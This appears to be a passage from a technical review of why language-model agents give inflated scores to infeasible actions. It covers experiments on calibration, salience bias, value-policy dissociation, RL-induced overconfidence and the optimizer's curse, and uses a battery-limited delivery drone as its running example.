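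One of the six methods was Tree of Thoughts, in which a model's own ratings guide the search. In this version, the model proposed continuations of a partial plan, rated each from 0 to 10, and kept the two best at each of six stages. Three of the four models succeeded less often with this method than when simply asked for a plan. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5 to 42.5 percent. On average, the method used about 22 times as many tokens. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results show no sign that the ratings steered the search away from impossible steps.

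Agents that acted step by step did worse still, and the best of them solved 40 percent. They could look up the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3 percent of their actions. An impossible action ended the episode, which happened in about two thirds of episodes on solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the environment does not cause the lower scores, because an agent can always read the task description, make a complete plan, and then execute it one step at a time. In one design, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before execution, but 66 percent of episodes still ended with an impossible action, compared with 67 percent without the review.

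These four models are old, and none was trained for long reasoning. The Gemini 3.1 Pro results described earlier show how much planning has improved since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Recognition of impossible tasks may not have improved as much, since the older models were much better at planning than at telling when no plan existed.

### Predicting success at a task

Researchers have studied language models' confidence most closely in programming, where running the code shows whether the attempt worked. In these experiments, models predict whether they will succeed at a whole task rather than rate alternative actions in one state, and they usually fail because they lack skill, not because of physical limits. The results still show how far a model's stated probability of success can differ from the real one.

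Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The prompt warned that a failure could be a very costly mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher probabilities on average to tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models generally ranked the tasks no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and better at ranking.

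In the second experiment, a model received nine programming contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 different sequences. The model could still see earlier contracts, so it could learn from its losses.

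If h is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac12 h-\tfrac12 f=\tfrac12\,(h-f).$$

A model that accepts every contract has h = f = 1 and earns nothing on average. A model that chooses at random also earns nothing on average, however few contracts it takes. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

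GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident, hardly changed how often it accepted contracts, and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect predictor would. Its profit rose although it got no better at ranking the tasks. Its estimates were at first too high to act on, but the formula implies that they already separated solvable from unsolvable contracts to some degree, since declining more would otherwise have earned nothing.

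All the models stayed overconfident to the end, even after failing half of the tasks in their context. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. Each model accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold, and the thresholds implied some risk aversion. The poor decisions came mainly from the inflated estimates. One limitation is that the testers switched off hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would.

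The third experiment used 499 longer software repairs and asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call. The ranking was significantly better at the end than at the start for only four models. On average, overconfidence increased in all the Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and later rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

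In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the code alone or after reviewing the finished work. The ROC area, introduced earlier, measures ranking, with 0.5 equal to chance.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | ROC area before the work | ROC area after the work |
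|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99 percent, but 78 of the 100 tasks ended in failure. Because no estimate can exceed 100 percent, at most two or three tasks can have received an estimate of 50 percent or less. This is the clearest measured case of scores that are both far too high and almost equal. The model's ROC area of 0.53 is consistent with this, though the tasks were different repairs and not competing actions.

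The other two models ranked the tasks somewhat better before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution made the reviewing model more confident. In one example, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand and named a detail it might get wrong. After seeing the code, it estimated 82 percent, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

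Estimates made during a run fell as the work went on, but in the earlier experiment they had risen. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell by similar amounts on successful and failed runs, so the drop gave little indication of which runs would succeed. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer.

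Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model's estimates dropped almost equally on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), so they became less inflated but no better for ranking successes above failures. Claude's estimates dropped by 0.08 on successes and 0.16 on failures. That difference would improve the ranking, but it too could be due to chance.

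### Ratings near the top of the scale

Language models often give near-equal scores when they grade written answers one at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the strongest models rated even the rejected answers between 7 and 8 on average. When the same question was repeated, the most consistent models gave their most common rating 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some models gave theirs only about half the time.

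Girrbach and colleagues report two accuracy figures for each model, and the difference between them is the share of ties. One counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher, and the other also accepts a tie. On the scale from 1 to 5, these were 50.1 and 92.6 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so 42.5 percent of pairs were ties. For InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, they were 16.9 and 85.9 percent, so 69 percent were ties.

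Doubling the number of points on the scale had very different effects on these two models.

| Model and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the finer scale, the Llama model gained more correct pairs than wrong ones, so the coarse scale had tied some pairs that the model could rank correctly. InternLM2.5 lost about half its ties, but its correct and wrong pairs increased by almost the same amount, much as they would if ties were broken at random. The finer scale therefore spread out InternLM2.5's scores without adding useful information.

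The proposed fix is to take the score from values inside the model instead of from the number it writes. Girrbach and colleagues tried the two probability-based scores described earlier (the average rating and the probability of a "yes") and a *linear probe*, a small model that learns to predict quality from the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probability-based scores picked the preferred answer at least as accurately as written ratings from 1 to 10, raising average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Probes helped most where the output probabilities were unreliable.

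The 5-point gain is small compared with the share of ties. The experiments also concern prose quality. A probe can recover a drone's energy shortfall only if the model has computed it in its activations, and these experiments did not test whether models compute such quantities.

### Plans with hidden faults

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models write workable plans for a robot cook. Its simulated kitchen has 77 kinds of action, 262 objects and explicit rules for what each action requires and changes. A program carries out each plan one step at a time, updating the state of every object. The study did not collect action scores from the models, so its results bear only on whether the plans are feasible.

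The program detects two kinds of fault. An *immediate failure* is an action whose precondition is false, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl. A *latent failure* breaks no precondition but spoils the result later. For example, a robot may slice raw chicken and then cut salad on the same unwashed board, which makes the meal unsafe even though every action works. The failure in the farm errand is also latent, since the drone can take off and deliver the parcel before the shortage of charge matters.

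Six models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. With a plain prompt, at most 17 percent of a model's plans were free of errors. Depending on the model, 66 to 99 percent of plans contained an immediate failure, 29 to 56 percent contained a latent failure, and 20 to 45 percent contained a mistake that no later action could undo. Immediate failures occurred most often because a step didn't match what the robot was holding.

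Lu and colleagues then prompted the models to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check the prediction for unmet preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if necessary. This is self-simulation because the language model makes all the predictions itself, without the program's output.

| Model | Error-free plans, plain prompt | Error-free plans, with self-simulation | Latent failures per plan, plain prompt | Latent failures per plan, with self-simulation |
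|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1.73 | 1.32 |

The two strongest models improved greatly, which suggests they had knowledge about consequences that they didn't use when writing a plan directly. Nearly half of their plans still contained an error. The weakest models made somewhat fewer errors per plan but almost never produced an error-free plan.

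A further test on GPT-5.4 separated the two parts of the instruction. Tracking the state without checking for hazards cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at about 1.1. Checking for hazards without tracking the state halved the latent failures and hardly affected the immediate ones. A rollout therefore has to represent the right quantity, such as a drone's battery charge and not only its position, and compare it with the right limit.

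When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the kitchen program's result after each action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. The program didn't signal when the agent contaminated something, and the extra actions the agent took to correct other mistakes gave it more chances to do so. Reasoning via Planning, an older method by Hao and colleagues in which a language model also predicts the next states, produced only two or three steps per recipe when about 25 were needed.

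### Recent models on physical tasks

The newest models are far better at following instructions when controlling a robot than at manipulating objects. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on controlling simulated robots in the RoboColiseum benchmark. The models scored between 86 and 99 percent on following instructions, such as picking up a block of a given colour, but only between 39 and 47 percent on general manipulation, such as pouring, scooping and sorting. The leading models built for robot control scored about 63 to 66 percent on manipulation.

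Physically unreachable targets explain only part of the gap, because a control program filtered many of them out. The language model proposed candidate motions, and the program checked whether the robot's joints could reach each target. It then executed the highest-ranked candidate that passed or, if none did, told the model why. Huang and colleagues attribute most manipulation failures to a limited understanding of how to handle particular objects. All four models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept trying to grasp the rim in ways that could pass the joint check but didn't work, until they ran out of steps.

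In a comparison with GPT-6 Astra that ran each task only once, the robot completed nine of ten tasks with a strict version of the joint check. It completed all ten with a looser version, which substituted an approximate motion when the exact target was out of reach. The additional task involved straightening an object, so the strict version may have rejected motions that were good enough. But the looser version needed an average of 46.9 planning decisions per task, compared with 16.7 for the strict version.

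In *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks in a benchmark called WorldLeague. The tasks require a robot to find hidden objects, fit things into narrow spaces or respond when the scene changes. Claude Fable 5.2 did best and completed 13 of the 60 tasks. Its average score for partial progress was 28.58 out of 100.

After each task, Zhou and colleagues asked the language-model systems questions about the scene and what had happened in it. A system answered every question correctly in 347 episodes, but in 249 of those (71.8 percent) it had made no measurable progress towards the goal. This shows that a system can describe a situation correctly and still fail to act effectively in it, but it doesn't measure overconfidence. A system that fails to fit a cutting board into a slot, and then correctly reports where the board ended up,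 has described its failure accurately. The testers could have learned whether it expected the board to fit only by asking before it tried.

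## Finding the cause of the inflated scores

The farm errand's score of 0.90 could have several causes, and each needs a different fix. The instruction to deliver parcels may outweigh the battery figure. The model may compute the shortfall internally without using it in the score. Training may have made the model too confident, or the model may give high numbers to whatever outcome the question names. Finally, an agent that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high. Several of these causes can occur together, so a tester has to change one thing at a time.

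### A conspicuous cue outweighs an unstated constraint

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The question gives the distance but doesn't mention this requirement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this kind of error "salience bias".

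Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the unstated requirement combine. For seven open models, they computed

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk}\mid d)-\log p(\text{drive}\mid d)$$

at 14 distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If the requirement ruled out walking, s would be negative at every distance for the car wash. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

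$$s_{\text{wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)-\delta,\qquad \delta\text{ between 2.0 and 10.1.}$$

A shift of 2 divides the odds of walking by about 7. In six of the models, the preference for walking a short distance outweighed the shift, so they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In all seven, the requirement acted as a term in a sum that a strong enough cue can outweigh, rather than as a hard constraint. SayCan's language score is also a probability of this kind, so the result is directly relevant to action scores.

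The same work introduces the Heuristic Override Benchmark, 500 prompts in which a tempting cue conflicts with a hidden constraint, such as a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription. When the constraint applied, 14 models answered correctly in 84.2 percent of trials on average. The average was only 61.5 percent when the constraint was that something had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. On 19 scenarios written in three versions with progressively weaker cues, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 percent.

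A model could also get these questions right by always choosing the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. In one pair, the object to be moved is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. If p_A is the probability of choosing the cautious action when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability when it doesn't, the model's *selectivity* is

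$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time it was needed but also 18 percent of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 chose it 92 percent of the time when it was needed and 31 percent when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.61. Human raters reached 0.87, but that score is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to select the test questions. The earlier drone test is the same kind of paired test, with only the battery charge changed.

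A tester can check for this cause by adding a clause that states the constraint and comparing its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of the same length. On CORE-100, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by at most 7 for the other models. Irrelevant clauses had almost no effect. In the drone's prompt, the tester could add either a sentence saying that the farm trip needs more charge than the battery holds or one describing the parcel's colour. If only the battery sentence lowers the farm's score, the model can use the constraint but failed to infer it or gave it too little weight. Varying the urgency of the farm's order then shows how strongly that cue affects the score.

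General advice to reason carefully helped much less than stating the constraint. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, including one that asked for a list of necessary conditions. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Making a prompt longer can also reduce accuracy. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash problem correctly in 100 of 100 trials with a structured reasoning prompt. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

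### The model has the information but doesn't act on it

*BrainBench* (2026) tested models on trick questions, and they averaged 40 percent on those involving implicit physical constraints. The paper attributes such errors to knowledge that the models have but fail to apply. Answers alone can't establish this, because a model that lacked the knowledge could give the same wrong answer, so researchers have examined the models' internal activations.

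Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B. In one environment, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles and sees only the neighbouring cells, but remembers those it has already seen. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations just before it chose a move, to predict how far from the goal each of the four moves would leave the agent. They then compared the probe's top-ranked move with the model's choice.

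In 34 to 58 percent of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent. When a model chose a worse move, the probe was right at least 95 percent of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe predicted which of two products would lead to a better purchase. It was right in 79 to 89 percent of the cases where the model chose the worse product. Luo and colleagues call this mismatch *value-policy dissociation*.

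A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the model's choice. To see whether the values could influence behaviour, the researchers changed the activations. Pushing them in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. They then recorded how activations differ when the values differ, for example when a grid cell is blocked instead of free, and fitted a matrix B to these differences:

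$$\Delta h\approx B\,\Delta v.$$

Here Δv is the change in the actions' values and Δh is the change in activations. Adding B times a desired value change shifted choices more reliably, especially in the later layers. The smaller Qwen model's success rate on the grid rose from 14 to 30 percent, and the larger one's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

These experiments provide less evidence about impossible actions. The grid probe learned only from valid moves, and a program replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move. In WebShop, the intervention lowered the rate of invalid actions for one model, from 9.7 to 6.2 percent, and raised it slightly for the other two.

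*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the drone. An agent running GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a fully visible 9-by-9 grid. In three cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose its move.

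To measure such failures more generally, they estimated the agent's belief q̂ about its current state from its activations, and the value g it places on each state from its past choices. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the *belief-action gap* is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{s\sim\hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr].$$

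The agent can also lose value because its belief is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues measure this loss separately, as the value the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting. When the model reasoned in writing before it moved, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore brought the actions closer to the decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. These figures are rough, because the fitted values predicted only 29 percent of unseen actions without reasoning and 45 percent with it, with four actions to choose from.

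Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect than changing the activations. Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct switched its preferred action in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, the added sentence switched the preferred action in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence switched it in 9.6 percent of cases. Steering the activations towards a chosen action worked 3.6 percent of the time, no better than steering them in a random direction.

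An evaluator can test any model, even without access to its activations, by asking it in a separate call whether the drone has enough charge for the round trip. If the answer is right but the action's score stays high, the evaluator can add the answer to the scoring prompt and request a new score. A drop means that the information was available but the scoring step didn't use it. Similarly, the robot-cooking plans improved once the models had to write down the effects of each action. The added answer must come from a reliable calculation, because the grid experiment shows that a model will also follow a false statement.

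### Training that rewards only correct answers

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way using GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

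On one set of competition problems, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent. Because accuracy rose, the ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But among the confidence bins where the model was overconfident, the average error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The ROC area fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for confidence computed from probabilities, and from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, for confidence stated in words.

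The reward gives the model no reason to be cautious. For a problem x, training maximises

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x),$$

the total probability of the correct answers. A hesitant correct answer earns as much as a confident one, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Ma and colleagues argue that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct answer. That is one optimum, but any spread over several correct answers scores equally well. The formula therefore permits extreme confidence without requiring it, and the measured increase is better evidence than the proof.

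Their remedy, called DCPO, makes the model write its answer first and then a confidence c. The correctness reward updates only the tokens of the answer, and a second reward updates only the tokens of the confidence:

$$r_c=-\bigl|c-\bigl(\lambda\bar R+(1-\lambda)R\bigr)\bigr|.$$

R is 1 if this answer is correct and 0 otherwise, R̄ is the share of correct answers in the group, and λ sets the balance between R and R̄. With this method, the model reached 60.8 percent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When both rewards updated all tokens, the figures were 57.3 percent and 0.258. An earlier method that adds a Brier-score penalty to the correctness reward reached 56.5 percent and 0.139.

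The absolute difference in this reward can still favour some overconfidence. Suppose the model solves a problem 80 percent of the time, cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and trains with λ = ½. The target is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.4 for a wrong one. The median target minimises the average absolute error, so the best confidence to state is 0.9, which is higher than the model's accuracy of 0.8.

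These experiments measured a model's confidence in its own answers to mathematics and programming problems. No comparable experiment on scores for physical actions appears to exist. One can test whether this training stage inflated a model's action scores by comparing versions from before and after it on the same decision points. Subtracting a constant undoes the change if the scores of feasible and infeasible actions rise by equal amounts, but rescaling can't restore a ranking that has gotten worse. Few companies release the earlier versions needed for this comparison. An outsider with only the final model can't tell how much of its overconfidence came from this training. Some may have been there earlier, since the original Qwen3-8B was already far too confident.

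### High numbers for whatever the question names

A model may also lean towards good outcomes in general. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success s⁺ and, separately, for the probability of failure s⁻, both from 0 to 100. They then computed

$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)=s^++s^--100.$$

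Fourteen of 16 models had a positive average skew, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had average skews of −5.1 and −7.7. Post-training seems to affect the skew, but not always in the same direction. The chat version had a lower skew than the base version in five pairs of Qwen models, but a higher one in four pairs of Llama models.

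A positive skew shows that a model's estimates for two opposite outcomes add up to more than 100. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism, but the formula doesn't quite support that interpretation. Exchanging s⁺ and s⁻ leaves the result unchanged, so the measure cannot distinguish a preference for good outcomes from a preference for bad ones. A model that gave every success 80 and every failure 20 would have a skew of zero, even if the true chances were equal. GPT-5.4-mini gave averages of about 57 for good outcomes and 56 for bad ones, which is better described as a tendency to give high numbers to whichever outcome it is asked about. This tendency still matters for an agent, because scoring prompts are usually about success.

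When the prompt warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew of 10. When the scenario gave the actual probability, every model repeated it and the skew vanished, but the models then had nothing left to estimate. The skew also changed with the wording of the question. In a small trial with seven models, questions about the importance of opportunities and risks gave skews of 16 to 42, while questions about whether to recommend an action gave skews of −13 to −69 for six of the seven.

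The corresponding test for the drone is to ask for the chances that the farm errand succeeds and that it fails. Estimates of 90 percent for both would point to this habit. Estimates of 90 percent for success and 10 percent for failure are consistent with each other but still wrong, so they must have another cause. Since a constant bias doesn't change the order of the errands, it matters mainly when the agent compares a score with a fixed threshold, for example by accepting any errand rated above 0.8.

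### Choosing the highest score inflates it

Even a scorer that is right on average will overstate the action the agent picks. Suppose n actions have the same true value v, and each score is v + σZ_i, where the Z_i are independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all n errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance for a single error. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest error, nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density. The expected top score is therefore

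$$\mathbb E[\max_i X_i]=v+\sigma\kappa_n,\qquad \kappa_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

For ten actions, κ is about 1.54. If every action has a true value of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected top score is 0.5 + 0.154, or about 0.65. Each score is unbiased before the choice, but the chosen action's score is too high by about 0.15 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, the highest-scoring of three equally good options looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, on average.

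The errors don't have to be independent. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if the errors for m equally good actions add up to zero and their average square is C > 0, the top score is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

With ten actions and C = 0.01, the minimum is 0.033, which occurs when nine actions are each scored 0.033 too high and the tenth is scored 0.3 too low.

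Two things reduce the inflation. An error that all candidates share raises or lowers every score equally, so it plays no part in which one wins, and only the errors particular to each action count. The inflation also shrinks when the actions really do differ in value, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both. If the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and σ now counts only the errors particular to each action, the average overstatement is

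$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,\kappa_n.$$

In the ten-action example, a spread of s = 0.2 reduces it from 0.154 to 0.069.

Hu and Tang observed the effect when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on new questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Language-model judges make systematic errors as well as random ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) selected the best of 16 programs by a judge's score and compared the scores with the results of running the code. The winners' scores were too high or too low depending on whether the instructions told the judge to be lenient or strict.

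If choosing the highest score caused the inflation, scoring the chosen action again with independent errors should bring its average score back to the true value. Double Q-learning, from van Hasselt and colleagues, uses this idea by choosing an action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. This reduced the inflation and led to better play in several Atari games. With a language model, however, sampling a second score corrects only for randomness between samples. If every score fails to account for the battery, the second will contain the same error as the first.

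The average score over all candidates also separates selection from the other causes, because selection inflates only the winner's score. In the earlier example, ten actions all scored 0.9 when only four were feasible, so the average was too high by 0.5. Selection could not have caused that error, because the scores were identical. It also cannot explain the farm errand's score of 0.90. The errand's true value is zero, so if errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, that score is nine standard deviations too high.

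### When the scorer lacks the information

More context can help when the scorer has overlooked a constraint that someone could state, and better use of the model's internal information can help when it has already worked out the shortfall. Both repairs assume that the relevant facts are in the prompt or follow from it. Extra context does less when the inflation comes from training or a habit of giving high numbers, and the repair is then to rescale the scores or retrain the model. When the inflation comes from picking the highest-scoring action, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the adjustment moves all the scores towards the same average by the same proportion, the top score becomes more realistic but the agent still chooses the same action.

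None of these repairs adds information that the prompt lacks. Suppose the drone has 50 percent of its charge, and the farm trip uses 44 percent in calm air but 55 percent in a strong wind. If the prompt doesn't mention the wind, a scorer that depends only on the prompt gives the trip the same score on calm and windy days, however well calibrated it is. Deciding whether to send the drone today requires a wind measurement and a way to convert it into energy use.

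## Improving the scores without simulating the action

When the prompt contains the relevant facts, a builder can try to improve the scores before building a simulator. Warnings in the prompt only partly correct inflated scores, and rescaling can't separate actions that have the same score. The fixes worth trying therefore either add information or change how the model produces the score.

The simplest approach is to ask for each score several times and average the answers, but this does little. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50-city routing puzzles with known shortest tours. Ministral-3-14B, a small open model, rated eight possible next cities. When the correct city wasn't the nearest one, its average rank was 5.11, both with one rating per city and with the average of 16, which is worse than the 4.5 expected from random ordering. Averaging only narrowed the gap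 between the correct city's score and the top score, from 20.5 to 12.3 points.

The entropy of the model's output is a better signal and takes almost no extra computation. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Hathidara found that low entropy predicted an agent's success in three text environments with areas under the ROC curve of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806, compared with 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462 for the same model's stated confidence. The builder needs access to the token probabilities to calculate entropy.

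Records of past runs can also improve the scores. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model review each finished run and label every step as productive or not. Before the agent takes a new action, the system retrieves similar past actions, some labeled productive and some not, and shows them to the scorer with the confidence it gave each one at the time. With GPT-5.4 on a set of recorded web tasks, this gave a calibration error of 0.176 and a ROC area of 0.704, compared with 0.500 and 0.502 for plain stated confidence. The highest ROC area among the other methods tested was 0.623.

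These tests covered web, phone and command-line tasks, not physical limits. The system also retrieves records by matching words, which is risky when a resource such as battery charge is limited. The record of a successful farm trip at 60 percent charge has almost the same wording as a request for that trip at 40 percent, so the scorer would have to account for the difference in charge.

### Scoring the change instead of the state

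A scorer may find it easier to judge whether the last step helped than to judge how promising the whole situation is. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built Budget-Aware Value Tree Search on this idea. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, with a limit on searches and on tokens, and it keeps a tree of partial attempts. After each step, the language model acts as a critic and reports only the change Δ, a whole number from −4 to 4. The program then updates the value:

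$$V(n')=\Phi\bigl(V(n)+\Delta\bigr).$$

Here n is the state before the step, n′ is the state after it, and Φ keeps the result between 1 and 10. The search starts with a value of 1. When a value reaches 8, the agent writes an answer. If the value rose but is still below 8, the agent continues in the same direction. If it didn't rise, the agent tries something different.

To choose which partial attempt to extend, the program uses the share r of the budget that remains (the lower of the shares for searches and tokens):

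$$P(n_i)=\frac{V(n_i)^{1/r}}{\sum_j V(n_j)^{1/r}}.$$

Suppose two attempts have values of 8 and 4. With the full budget, the program picks the better one 67 percent of the time. With a fifth of the budget left, the exponent is 5, so the odds are 32 to 1 and the program picks the better one 97 percent of the time.

With GPT-OSS-20B and five searches, the method got 33.8 percent of answers exactly right across four sets of questions. A baseline that samples separate attempts and takes a majority vote got 33.4 percent with twenty searches. Li and colleagues also tested the method's parts by adding them one at a time, with a limit of ten searches. The baseline scored 26.8 percent. A tree that chose attempts at random scored 21.5 percent, adding the critic raised this to 30.9, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8. The critic scores changes, but they never compared it with one that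 scores the whole state, so these results don't show that this way of scoring reduces overconfidence.

The update formula also limits how much the method can help choose between actions. All actions from the same state share V(n), so only Δ ranks them. At the start, where the value is at its minimum, the new value can only be an integer from 1 to 5, so ten candidates must produce ties. Errors also add up along a path. If the critic gives one point too many at each step, the value will reach the answering threshold after seven useless steps.

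A more serious problem for the drone is that the critic judges a step after the agent has taken it. That is acceptable for a web search, which costs half a cent at the price Li and colleagues assume, but not for a flight to the farm. To judge the flight beforehand, the critic would need a world model to predict the resulting state. The critic's prompt also omits the remaining budget. The exponent reduces exploration as the budget shrinks, but nothing checks whether the steps still needed will fit within that budget.

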